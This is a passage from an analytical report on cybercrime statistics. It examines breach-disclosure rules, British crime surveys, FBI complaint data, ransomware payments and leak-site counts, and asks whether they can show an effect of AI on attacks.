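By January 2015, 48 of the 50 US states had laws requiring organisations to disclose breaches of sensitive customer data, according to Edwards and colleagues. Three newer sets of rules will affect the next decade of records.

| | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Publicly traded companies | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material | Began in December 2023 |
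| CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure | An estimated 316,244 entities under the proposed rule | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | Final rule still under White House review on 10 November 2026 |
| NIS2, an EU directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month | National laws were due in October 2024, but many countries were late |

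The SEC began applying its disclosure rule in December 2023, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE. The rule adds to the public record by requiring companies to disclose material incidents to investors. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material, not from the break-in. A petition summarised by LexBlog asked the SEC to withdraw the requirement, partly because companies struggle to tell mandatory disclosures from voluntary ones. If the SEC withdrew it, the number of disclosed incidents could fall even if security did not improve.

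CIRCIA would work differently because reports would go to CISA. Mascellino (2026) explains in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. CISA published a proposed CIRCIA rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 legal deadline for a final version, and sent one to the White House on 1 October 2026.

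The rule could have a very large effect on the numbers. If 5% of the estimated 316,244 entities (PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*, 2026) reported one incident a year, CISA would receive about 15,800 reports, more than the number of incidents now added to Zywave's database each year. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that some companies that commented on the proposal feared its definition of an incident would flood CISA with low-impact reports. A narrower definition in the final rule would reduce the total, again for reasons unrelated to attackers.

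CISA also changed its voluntary reporting form in November 2026. The form now has more detailed questions about whether an incident involved malware, deception, hacking or an insider, and describes attackers' behaviour using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. New reports should be easier to compare with each other, but harder to compare with older ones.

Analysts can limit the distortion of the trend by marking each incident that would have entered the record under the old rules and extending the old series with only those incidents. They can also compare countries, because NIS2 took effect at different times in different countries. A jump in reports that follows each country's starting date probably comes from the law, whereas a rise everywhere at once is more likely to reflect a real increase in incidents. Edwards and colleagues proposed a similar before-and-after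 test for American disclosure laws.

### American breach records for 2025 and 2026

The Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), an American non-profit that helps victims of identity crime, publishes more recent counts. It recorded 1,732 data compromises in the first half of 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *ITRC* (2025), and a record 3,321 in the whole year. It counted 1,803 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026).

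Recorded breaches rose 4% in a year, while the monthly number of newly disclosed flaws (CVEs) was already about 70% higher by May 2026 than a year earlier. This gap doesn't show that the additional flaws were harmless, because breaches are reported with a lag and disclosures grew much more after June.

The Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC) projects about 3,600 data compromises for 2026 by doubling the first-half count. Doubling the first half of 2025 would have given 3,464 for that year, about 4% too many. If the second half of 2026 falls below the first by the same proportion as in 2025, the total will be closer to 3,460, which would still be a record. The ITRC's *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025) explains that the organization added a category in 2025 for old stolen data that criminals collect and recirculate, so comparisons with earlier years need some care.

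The number of people affected is much less stable. The ITRC estimates that companies issued 471 million victim notices in the first half of 2026, almost three times as many as a year earlier. One breach, at the company behind the Canvas education platform, accounts for 275 million of them, and that figure may include people outside the United States. Without that breach, the total is 196 million, 18% above the first half of 2025.

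The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, whose earlier data Edwards and colleagues used, reports different totals for the same six months. Its *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found 5,429 filings with state agencies and the federal health department, which described 1,969 separate breaches affecting at least 343 million people. The Canvas breach accounts for nearly 80% of those people. Without it, roughly 70 million remain, little more than a third of the ITRC's figure without Canvas. The two organisations differ by only 9% on the number of breaches, so breach counts are a better basis for a trend than victim counts. Counting filings would be misleading, since one breach can produce many.

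Neither source has much information about how attackers got in. Nearly every company once gave details of its breach, but only 30% did in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *ITRC* (2026). The Identity Theft Resource Center found details of the attack method in 24% of notices in the first half of 2026, the lowest share it has recorded. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse could not determine the cause of one in three breaches.

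This makes AI's effects harder to detect in breach records. The ITRC counted 14 zero-day attacks in the first half of 2026, compared with 17 in all of 2025, and attributes the rise partly to AI tools that find flaws faster than people can. Because so few notices explain the attack, the true numbers are probably higher in both periods, and the true growth could be faster or slower. Surveys of a random sample of organisations don't depend on public disclosure, but they still miss incidents that the organisations haven't noticed.

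## Random-sample surveys: British figures on breaches and computer crime

Survey researchers, unlike compilers of public breach records, choose organisations or people at random and ask them in confidence what has happened to them. A company that would never announce a breach is as likely to be chosen as one that would, and a new disclosure law doesn't change who gets asked. Researchers also know the total number of organisations or people, so they can calculate a rate for the whole population, which Cyentia could not do in IRIS.

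Britain runs two annual random-sample surveys that cover breaches and computer crime. The latest results show attacks on businesses holding steady and fraud against individuals rising, but they cover almost none of the period since disclosed flaws surged in 2026.

### The survey of organisations

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is the latest in an annual series from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, the interior ministry. Between August and December 2025, the research firm Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses, 1,085 charities and 577 schools, colleges and universities, mostly by telephone. It drew the businesses at random from a commercial database, leaving out sole traders and public bodies, and asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security. Large firms are rare, so Ipsos interviewed extra ones and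 then gave their answers less weight. Firms with at least 250 staff make up 7% of the interviews but 1% of the weighted result.

Interviewers read out a list of events, such as ransomware, viruses and attempts to hack a bank account, and ask which the organisation has experienced in the past year, whether or not they caused harm. The list includes phishing emails that staff ignored, so a firm that received one fraudulent email and had no other incident counts as having had a breach or attack. DSIT also asks follow-up questions to identify cyber crimes, which exclude attacks that software stopped. Phishing counts as a crime only if an employee engaged with the message or the sender targeted that organisation specifically.

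| Share of businesses | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| Ransomware attack | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Any cyber crime | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| Any cyber crime other than phishing | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Back to normal within a day (of those attacked) | 92% | 92% | 87% |

The series began in 2015/16, but DSIT changed the wording of the main question in 2023/24, so only the three editions from that year onward are comparable. Later changes were smaller. In 2025/26, for example, Ipsos began to weight businesses by region as well as by size and sector.

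Attacks did not become more common over these three editions, but they may have become more harmful. Fewer of the affected businesses recovered within a day, and the share that lost revenue or share value rose from 2% to 5% in the last year. Even so, the median cost of a business's most disruptive attack was £0, and 95% of businesses put it at £4,000 or less.

The survey is much less useful for measuring total losses. DSIT has stopped publishing mean costs because a few expensive attacks dominate them, and it advises against using the answers to estimate a national total. Ipsos samples only about one business in 670, so it will usually miss the rare attacks that do the most damage.

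The survey shows how much the public record leaves out. DSIT estimates that British businesses suffered about 70,000 cyber crimes other than phishing in a year, roughly six times the number of incidents IRIS lists worldwide for 2024. This estimate is rough because a few firms attacked many times can inflate it.

### How large a change has to be

Suppose that 45% of a random sample of 2,000 firms report an attack. The standard error, which measures how far such a result typically falls from the true rate, is

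√(0.45 × 0.55 / 2,000) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

A comparison of two years contains two such errors, which combine to 1.1 × √2, or about 1.6 points. If nothing has changed, the two results will differ by less than about 3 points (twice the combined error) 19 times out of 20, so an analyst can't tell a change of under 3 points from chance.

Weighting raises this threshold to about 3.7 points. The survey oversamples large firms, which count for very little in the total, so its 2,112 interviews are only as precise as a simple random sample of 1,376. The fall from 50% to 43% was nearly twice the threshold, so it was probably not chance, although the true fall could have been anywhere from 3 to 11 points. The measured rate has stayed level since then, but the true rate could have risen or fallen by up to 3.7 points, or about 50,000 businesses. Ipsos interviewed only 155 large firms, so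 the rate among them would have to change by more than 10 points to be distinguishable from chance.

DSIT plans to publish more uncertainty ranges after the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026). But those ranges won't cover any error caused by differences between the firms that take part and those that don't. Only 7% of the businesses that Ipsos tried to reach completed an interview. Adjusted for unusable phone numbers and ineligible firms, the response rate was 13%, compared with 27% in 2020.

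A small difference in willingness to take part could matter more than sampling error. Suppose 47% of firms have been attacked, and 12% of those agree to an interview, compared with 14% of the others. The survey's estimate would be 43%. DSIT acknowledges that badly hit firms may be less inclined to take part, but has no direct evidence that they are. It also notes that low response rates often don't produce much bias. If the bias is the same every year, the trend will still be roughly right.

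### Fraud and hacking against individuals

The Crime Survey for England and Wales covers people aged 16 and over in private households, so it leaves out businesses and people in places such as care homes and student halls. Interviewers visit respondents and ask about crimes in the previous 12 months, including unreported ones. Nelson (2026), in *Lawless Britain*, puts the sample at about 30,000 people.

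The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes the results, has comparable figures for fraud and computer misuse (hacking and viruses) starting with the year to March 2017. It has no estimates for the two years to March 2022 because the pandemic stopped face-to-face interviews. The 2024 figures below come from a summary by Neighbourhood Watch, a crime prevention charity, and the 2023 figures are calculated from the percentage changes in that summary.

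| | Fraud incidents | Computer misuse incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2017 | 3.4m | 1.8m |
| 2023 (implied) | 3.1m | 980,000 |
| 2024 | 4.1m | 757,000 |
| Year to June 2025 | 4.1m | 663,000 |
| Year to June 2026 | 4.5m | 817,000 |

In 2024, fraud rose by a third while computer misuse fell by almost a quarter. In the latest year, fraud rose by 11% and computer misuse by 23%. But computer misuse was still less than half its 2017 level, so whether hacking of individuals has risen or fallen depends on the starting year.

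The 23% rise is also imprecise. In a sample of 30,000 people, the national figures of 663,000 and 817,000 incidents would correspond to about 400 and 500 incidents. With counts that small, the true rise could be from under 10% to about 40%, and the range is wider if the sample is less precise than a simple random one. The count of frauds is about five times larger, so an 11% rise in fraud is easier to distinguish from chance.

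The number of frauds is a poor guide to the money lost. According to the ONS, about 3 million of the 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025 involved a loss. Of those, 70% cost the victim less than £250, while 1% cost £10,000 or more. The 2.1 million smallest losses therefore totalled at most about £525 million, and the 30,000 largest at least £300 million. A modest increase in the largest frauds could outweigh a big fall in the small ones.

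The latest figures also describe an earlier period than their label suggests. People interviewed in July 2025 could report events from as far back as July 2024. If ONS spreads its interviews evenly over the year, April and May 2026 make up only about 2% of the period people were asked about. Any effect of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would therefore barely change the figures. The survey of organisations ended in December 2025, so it can't show any effect. If DSIT keeps to its timetable, its first results covering 2026 will appear in spring 2027.

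### When surveys and official records disagree

Official records of fraud in England and Wales combine reports from three sources. Victims report to a national centre, Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud in December 2025. Two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, pass on cases from their member companies.

| Change from the year before | Year to March 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
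| Fraud in the Crime Survey | +31% | +11% |
| Fraud reports from all three sources | +1% | about +40% |

Victim Support's *A shocking rise in fraud incidents* gives the survey figure for the year to March 2025. The 1% comes from an unsigned news summary, *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*, which gives a total of 1.2 million recorded frauds. That total fits ONS's later figures, from which the 40% is calculated.

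Fraud rose more in the first period than in the second, according to the survey. Recorded fraud was flat in the first period and rose sharply in the second, which someone who looked only at the records might attribute to AI. The jump in the records came mostly from UK Finance, whose reports rose by 79% to around a million. ONS attributes this mainly to closer engagement with UK Finance's members. Reports from the public rose by 15%, and ONS thinks some of this increase reflects improvements to the reporting system.

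The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* shows an 87% rise in fraud and computer misuse offences that the national centre referred to police for investigation. In the same year, recorded fraud rose by 1% and fraud measured by the survey rose by 31%. The number of referrals depends on which cases the centre considers worth investigating, so it can change a great deal even if crime doesn't.

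For computer misuse, the records understated the latest rise. Report Fraud recorded 62,241 offences in the year to June 2026, 9% more than a year earlier, while the survey estimate rose by 23%. The recorded number is about 8% of the survey estimate. The reporting rate for individuals is probably lower, because the recorded number can also include reports from organisations.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

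Surveys, like incident records, miss attacks that the victims haven't noticed, and AI can distort the results in either direction by helping firms detect attacks or helping criminals disguise them. In this invented example, both distortions are large enough to reverse the trend:

| | Before | AI makes phishing more convincing | AI improves monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms attacked | 500 | 600 | 450 |
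| Share that notice | 80% | 65% | 96% |
| Firms that report an attack in the survey | 400 | 390 | 432 |

In the middle column, attacks rise by 20% but the survey shows a slight fall. In the last column, attacks fall by 10% but the survey shows a rise of 8%.

This makes the fall from 50% to 43% harder to interpret. TechRound, a British business site, reports that officials traced the fall to fewer very small and small businesses reporting phishing, while the figures for medium and large firms changed little. Small firms may have received fewer phishing emails or recognised fewer of them. They are less likely than larger ones to have monitoring software to catch what staff miss. DSIT suggests that weaker monitoring may also partly explain why only 42% of businesses with fewer than ten staff reported an attack in 2025/26, compared with 69% of large ones.

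The share of businesses that suffered a cyber crime fell from 22% to 20%. If small firms had just stopped recognising phishing, that share should have risen, because more of them would have fallen for it. The drop slightly favours a real fall in attacks, though a change that small could be chance, and some firms may not have noticed the crimes either.

Several larger companies told interviewers that phishing had increased, but DSIT could not tell whether criminals were sending more of it or the companies' software was catching more. One large firm said its systems blocked over 1,000 attempts a week.

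Businesses are less likely to overlook actual damage than a deceptive email, so damage is a better basis for a trend. Among businesses that reported an attack, 19% suffered a consequence such as stolen money or lost access to files, up from 16% the year before. The share of all businesses that suffered one rose from about 7% to 8%, a change well within sampling error. Individuals, too, are more likely to notice fraud that takes money from their bank account than a stranger reading their email. Unauthorised access to personal information accounts for 689,000 of the 817,000 computer misuse incidents, and people may learn of it only when a company warns them. More warnings could therefore raise the computer misuse figure even if the amount of hacking stayed the same.

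### What a survey would need to detect an effect of AI

Neither survey currently measures the use of AI in attacks. ONS's latest bulletin has no breakdown by AI use, and the two AI questions DSIT added in 2025/26 are about organisations' own use. DSIT found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools. Among the 31% that were using, adopting or actively considering AI, about a quarter had security practices to manage the risks. DSIT also tested a question on AI in defence but dropped it because the answers were of limited use and the interview was already long.

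Asking victims whether the attacker used AI would not help much. In DSIT's longer interviews, most organisations were not explicitly aware of AI in the attacks they had faced, but assumed that criminals used it. Some worried that phishing emails now contained fewer grammatical errors, but a criminal who writes well could produce such emails without AI.

Comparing businesses that use AI with those that don't is more promising, but a simple comparison would mislead. Large firms are more than twice as likely as the average business to have adopted AI tools, and they also report more attacks. Researchers could compare firms of similar size and sector. Even then, because only a fifth of businesses use AI, attack rates in the two groups would have to differ by more than about 6 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

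DSIT would need a much larger sample to detect a moderate effect. Suppose AI raised the share of businesses that suffer a cyber crime other than phishing by a fifth, from 3% to 3.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise from one year to the next, DSIT would need about 21,000 interviews a year, ten times as many as now. At the current response rate, Ipsos would have to approach about 300,000 businesses, a fifth of all those with employees. Interviewing the same firms every year would reduce the number needed, because lasting differences between firms would no longer add noise to the comparison. DSIT ran a separate survey of this kind for larger organisations until 2025.

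Surveys outside Britain could add evidence. Statistics Canada regularly surveys businesses about cyber incidents, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, includes security incidents in some editions of its survey of business technology use. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics asks people about identity theft, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics asks about personal fraud. The reported levels aren't directly comparable, since Statistics Canada and Eurostat focus on incidents that affected the business, while DSIT includes phishing emails that staff ignored. Analysts could still check whether the trends change direction at the same time.

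Question wording also has to stay the same, or change in a way that preserves the trend. DSIT already puts some questions to a random half of its sample. If it had put the old main question to one half and the new one to the other in 2023/24, it could have estimated the effect of the new wording and linked the two series.

Finally, a survey would have to measure how much people notice. About 22% of businesses already test their staff, for example with mock phishing emails. Each year, DSIT could write such emails with whatever AI tools criminals were then using, send them to a random group of volunteer firms, and record the share that staff recognised. If that share fell from 80% to 65%, as in the invented example, while the count of phishing attacks stayed flat, analysts would know that the actual number of attacks had risen.

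## Money taken: complaints to the FBI and ransom payments

Surveys like these provide little information about total losses, but two yearly series count the money taken. The FBI adds up what victims of online crime say they lost. Chainalysis, a firm that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, adds up the ransom payments it can trace to gangs. Reported losses reached a record $20.9 billion in 2025, while ransom payments were about 30% below their 2023 level. The two series cover largely different crimes, so both trends can be real.

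### Who complains to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints through its website. Police encourage and often direct victims to file there, according to IC3's brochure. The centre can alert banks to freeze a fraudulent transfer if the case meets certain criteria, so someone who wired $200,000 yesterday has far more reason to file than someone who lost $50. IC3's figures therefore probably capture a larger share of the money lost than of the victims. Victims report the loss amounts themselves, and some may include fictitious profits shown on a fake trading site.

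| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 880,418 | 859,532 | 1,008,597 |
| Reported losses | $12.5bn | $16.6bn | $20.9bn |
| Average loss per complaint | $14,200 | $19,300 | $20,700 |

In 2024, losses rose by a third although complaints fell by 2%. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) lists the rising losses among several troubling trends in the consequences of attacks. Losses can rise while complaints fall because a few types of crime account for most of the money. Investment fraud, in which criminals persuade people to invest in something worthless or imaginary, made up 7% of complaints in 2025 but 41% of losses, according to Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026). The average loss was about $119,000 per complaint. Phishing and spoofing drew the most complaints, 191,561, but many people who report a phishing message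 have lost nothing. If 50,000 fewer people reported such messages and 10,000 more reported investment fraud at the average loss, complaints would fall by 40,000 and losses would rise by about $1.2 billion.

In 2025, by contrast, complaints rose by 17% and the average loss by only 7%, so most of the 26% rise in total losses came from more people filing. There may have been more victims, or a larger share of victims may have reported their losses (say, 11.7% instead of 10%).

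Inflation and population growth explain little of the rise. American consumer prices rose by a little under 3% between 2024 and 2025, and the population by about 0.5%. In 2025 dollars, reported losses rose from about $50 per resident to $61, an increase of 22%, compared with 26% before adjustment. Over longer periods, inflation and population growth matter more, as does the growth of online life. IC3 received 288,000 complaints in 2015, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*, and people had fewer ways to lose money online then.

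After investment fraud, the largest category was business email fraud, at $3.05 billion. In this type of fraud, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks staff to send a payment to a new account. Fake technical support came third, at $2.13 billion.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, accounts for almost none of the losses reported to the FBI. ScamVerify, a scam-checking service, gives the FBI's figure for 2025 as $32.3 million, or 0.15% of the total. The FBI recorded about $60 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. These swings are weak evidence about ransomware, because some companies report an attack without stating a loss, and the FBI leaves lost business and repair costs out of this category.

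### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report on 2025. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, which is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses, according to the trade site PPC Land. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, almost twice the overall average. This doesn't show that AI makes a given fraud more lucrative, because most of the losses came from investment fraud, which is expensive with or without AI. It accounted for $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

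The count covers complaints that refer to AI, so it depends on what victims noticed or suspected. The FBI acknowledges that the count may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". But it may also include scams that didn't use AI. A victim may wrongly suspect that a caller's voice was artificial, or may mention AI only because the fake investment was supposedly an AI trading program.

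A second year of data will not fix this, because a doubled count in 2026 could mean that criminals used AI twice as often or that victims had heard more about it. The FBI could learn more by drawing a random sample of complaints each year and having investigators examine the messages, recordings and accounts involved. That would measure how often criminals use AI, but not how much less money they would have taken without it.

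### Following ransoms on the blockchain

Ransomware gangs still mostly demand bitcoin, although other cryptocurrencies have gained ground in other kinds of crime, according to Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. Every bitcoin payment appears on a public ledger, the blockchain, which shows the amount, the time and the addresses that sent and received it, but not who owns those addresses.

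According to the training organisation SANS, Chainalysis fills that gap with addresses from ransom notes, posts on criminal forums and firms that help victims respond. Once analysts know that an address belongs to a gang, they can count every payment into it, including payments from victims who told nobody. They can also trace where the money goes next. If a gang moves several ransoms into one wallet, the other addresses that sent money there probably received ransoms too. Information from one victim can therefore reveal payments by many others who never reported them, which no complaint centre can do.

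First estimates of ransom payments are nearly always too low because tracing firms identify some payments late. If a response firm passes on an address in mid-2026 that received $3 million in 2025, the money is added to a revised total for 2025. The standard of proof adds to the delay. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) explains that tracing firms report only what they can prove with more than 99% accuracy, so they rarely label a legitimate address as criminal but miss many criminal ones.

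| Payments in | First estimate | Later estimate | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1bn | about $1.25bn | about +14% |
| 2024 | $814m | $892m | +10% |
| 2025 | $820m | $900m or so expected | |

The 2023 figures come from ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* and TechRadar's *Less than half of ransomware incidents end in payment*. The other figures come from Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), which gives the firm's latest annual total.

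In early 2025, Chainalysis announced that ransom payments had fallen by 35% in 2024. This overstated the fall because it compared the first estimate for 2024, $814 million, with an estimate for 2023 that had already been revised upward over a year. The fall was still large, at 26% when comparing first estimates for both years and 29% when comparing later ones.

The same problem affects the 8% fall reported for 2025. The first estimates for the two years are almost identical, and if the 2025 total grows as much as the 2024 total did, it will reach $899 million, slightly above 2024. The reported difference of $72 million is also smaller than the $75 million that one victim paid to a gang called Dark Angels in 2024. TechTarget gives that payment as a reason Chainalysis had at first expected a record year.

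The best evidence so far on ransom payments in 2026 comes from Coveware, a company that helps victims deal with extortion. Its report *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) puts the average payment in the company's own cases at $1.03 million in the third quarter, and the median at $400,000. A year earlier, the average was $376,941, the median was $140,000, and 23% of victims paid, as TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* reports. At those rates, a hundred attacks would have brought in about $8.7 million. If a fifth of victims paid in the third quarter of 2026, a hundred attacks would have brought in more than $20 million.

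So total ransom payments may well rise in 2026 even though most victims refuse to pay. However, Coveware has data only on its own clients, and its figures can change sharply from quarter to quarter. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the average payment fell by 45% while the median rose by 167%.

### Record numbers of victims on extortion sites

Most ransomware gangs now steal data and threaten to publish it, whether or not they also lock it. They pressure victims by naming them on extortion sites, also called leak sites. Check Point Research, part of a security vendor, counts the names posted each quarter.

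| Quarter | Victims listed |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 1,270 |
| July to September 2025 | 1,592 |
| January to March 2026 | 2,122 |
| April to June 2026 | 2,139 |
| July to September 2026 | 2,830 |

The last figure comes from *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) and is a record, 78% above the same quarter of 2025. The research site Comparitech also counted a record 2,627 claimed attacks, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026). The rise was sudden. In May, *The State of Ransomware* (Check Point Research, 2026) described the long growth trend as stabilising, and the antivirus maker Bitdefender's count for the first half of the year was only 6% higher than for the same period of 2025, based on figures in *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (Inside IT, 2026).

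Criminals write these lists and have reasons to exaggerate. The response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims in 2025 or copied names from other gangs' sites. In July 2026, a group called DeadLock published a batch of apparently older cases. That inflated July's count but can't explain the record. Even September, the quietest month of the quarter, had 824 victims, above the spring average of 713 a month.

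A more basic problem is that a victim who pays quickly may never appear. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 companies and 40% pay, so the sites list the other 600. The next year gangs attack 1,000 again but only 20% pay. The sites now list 800 victims, a third more, because companies have become better at refusing. If gangs list exactly those who don't pay, then

attacks ≈ listed victims / (1 − share who pay)

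The correction changes little with Coveware's payment rates. About 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025 and a little over 20% paid a year later, so attacks rose by roughly 73%, while listings rose by 78%.

With Chainalysis's payment rates, the formula instead gives a 25% fall in attacks in 2025. Chainalysis thinks the share of victims who paid may have dropped to 28% that year, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's 2024 figure as 64%. Listings rose by 50% in 2025, according to the monitoring service eCrime.ch. But the 64% is hard to rely on, because a year earlier Chainalysis's research had put the 2024 share at less than half, according to the title of TechRadar's article. The formula is also too strict in assuming that listed companies didn't pay, since Chainalysis notes that some may have.

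Payment rates vary between groups of victims. In a survey by the security firm Sophos, 48% of victims with encrypted data paid the ransom, about the same as in the previous four years. Those companies had lost access to their files, whereas many of Coveware's clients faced only a threat that their data would be published.

### Why more victims have not meant more revenue

Between 2023 and 2025, listings rose while ransom payments fell. People have proposed at least four explanations, which have different implications for whether defenders are winning.

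The simplest explanation is that victims have learned to refuse to pay. A company that pays to keep stolen data private usually still has to notify regulators and customers, and it gets only a promise in return, which can fail. For example, Coveware describes a leak of the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats that identified several companies that had paid to keep their breach secret. Another gang, Cl0p, has run five campaigns, each stealing data from many organisations through a flaw in one widely used product. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021, which probably earned tens of millions of dollars, and describes weaker returns since.

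The second explanation, which Arete stresses, is better backups and monitoring. Backups let a company restore locked files, but they don't help against a threat to publish stolen data. In the third quarter of 2025, only 19% of Coveware's clients paid when data theft was the only threat, compared with 23% of all clients. If backups were the main reason payments fell, payment should have become rare for locked files but stayed common for stolen data. Backups probably reduce payments mainly by pushing gangs towards data theft, for which victims are less willing to pay.

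The 2024 fall in ransom payments coincided with police action. An international operation disrupted LockBit, then a leading gang, in February 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 35% as Victims Resist Demands* reports that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% between the first and second halves of that year. Another large gang, BlackCat, shut down after its attack on the American health payments company Change Healthcare, apparently cheating its partners. Neither event stopped the people involved from working elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2026, 117 groups claimed at least one victim, 42 of them for the first time. The ten largest groups accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% at the start of the year.

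The last explanation is that gangs have moved to smaller targets. Corsin Camichel, who founded eCrime.ch, sees fewer large intrusions and more attacks on small and medium-sized firms, on the theory that "smaller victims pay faster". Chainalysis found that the median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, although a shift to smaller targets would, on its own, lower it. Both findings could be right if small firms have mostly stopped paying, because the payments still being made would be larger ones.

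I would not try to estimate how much each of these causes contributed to the fall from the current evidence, but victims' refusal to pay seems necessary to any explanation. Police action can't easily explain why payments stayed flat in 2025 while other gangs listed 50% more victims.

### What gangs earn is not what victims lose

Chainalysis measures criminal revenue, which Anderson and colleagues kept separate from the cost to society. The two are close in most fraud, because the victim's main loss is the money the criminal receives, but a ransomware attack can cost society far more than it earns the criminals. The casino company MGM Resorts put its damages from a 2023 attack at over $100 million, but it refused to pay the ransom, so the attack added nothing to the revenue series. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and did an estimated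 £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of economic damage, three times what Chainalysis has traced to all ransomware gangs worldwide for that year.

Victims also lose far more than gangs collect in more ordinary attacks. Sophos found an average recovery cost of $1.7 million per incident, up 11% in a year. At that average, fewer than 500 victims would lose as much as all ransomware gangs are known to have earned in 2025. IRIS also reports typical ransomware losses in the millions, far above Chainalysis's median payment.

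Revenue and damage can also move in opposite directions. Suppose gangs attack 100 companies, each attack causes $1 million of disruption, and 50 victims pay $500,000 each. The gangs earn $25 million and the victims lose $125 million. The next year there are 150 attacks and only 30 victims pay. Revenue falls by 40% to $15 million, while victims' losses rise by 32% to $165 million. This assumes that paying does not shorten the disruption. If it does, victims who refuse to pay lose even more, although their refusal may spare later victims by making the crime less profitable.

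A fall in ransom payments is therefore good evidence that extortion has become less profitable, but weak evidence that harm has fallen. Insurers' records are a better measure of harm because they include the cost of interrupted business.

### What each series could show about AI

The FBI's series would mainly reflect AI's effect on persuasion and impersonation. A model can write fluent messages in any language, imitate a manager's voice and keep up a friendly conversation with hundreds of targets for weeks. If this works, losses should grow in investment fraud, business email fraud and fake technical support, which together made up two-thirds of reported losses in 2025. The series also reflects defence, because a transfer that a bank's AI blocks in time causes no loss. AI's discovery of software flaws would barely affect the series, since little of this fraud depends on them.

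Outsiders can check part of the fraud series on the blockchain. Burns Koven (2026) told a US Senate committee that Chainalysis estimated cryptocurrency scams took a record $17 billion worldwide in 2025. Americans reported more than $11 billion of cryptocurrency losses to the FBI that year. If only a tenth of American losses reached the FBI, the true American figure would be far above the worldwide estimate. Either people with large losses report much more often than other victims, or tracing misses most scam payments, or both. But the two sources depend on different kinds of reporting, so a rise in both would be more convincing than a rise in only one.

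Ransomware depends more on breaking in, so it should respond sooner if AI helps attackers find and use flaws. The record on extortion sites came in the same months as the surge in disclosed flaws, and the many new groups are what one would expect if AI let less skilled people run attacks. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* uses leaked chats from The Gentlemen to argue that building a leading gang now takes very little. Yet many groups need no software flaw. Coveware warned in October that several were phoning senior partners at law firms and tricking them into giving up data. The breakup of large gangs would also produce new group names without help from AI.

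The market for stolen access gives an earlier signal. Initial access brokers break into networks and sell the entry to other criminals. Chainalysis found that ransom payments and listings of American victims tended to rise in the month after days when brokers received unusually large sums. According to the monitoring firm Darkweb IQ, the average price of access fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, a drop it attributes to automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of stolen passwords. But the number of private offers it tracked peaked at 1,127 in June 2025 and was down to 675 in January 2026, only 4% more than a year before, so there was no sign at that point of a continuing surge in new break-ins.

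Neither yearly total yet covers 2026, the year of the flaw surge. The FBI released its 2025 figures in April 2026 and Chainalysis released its own in February, so the first 2026 totals should appear in early 2027. Chainalysis will probably revise its figure upwards a year later.

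## Insurance claims and the rare, very large losses

Insurers know how many policies they have sold, and they check losses before they pay. Few other sources have both advantages. Public breach records lack a reliable count of the organizations at risk, and the FBI relies on victims' own loss figures. Claims data suggest that in 2025 attacks on insured small firms did less damage on average, while the average claim from the largest firms doubled in cost. Claims data can't show whether total losses are falling, because a few enormous events largely determine the total.

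### Claims, policies and premiums

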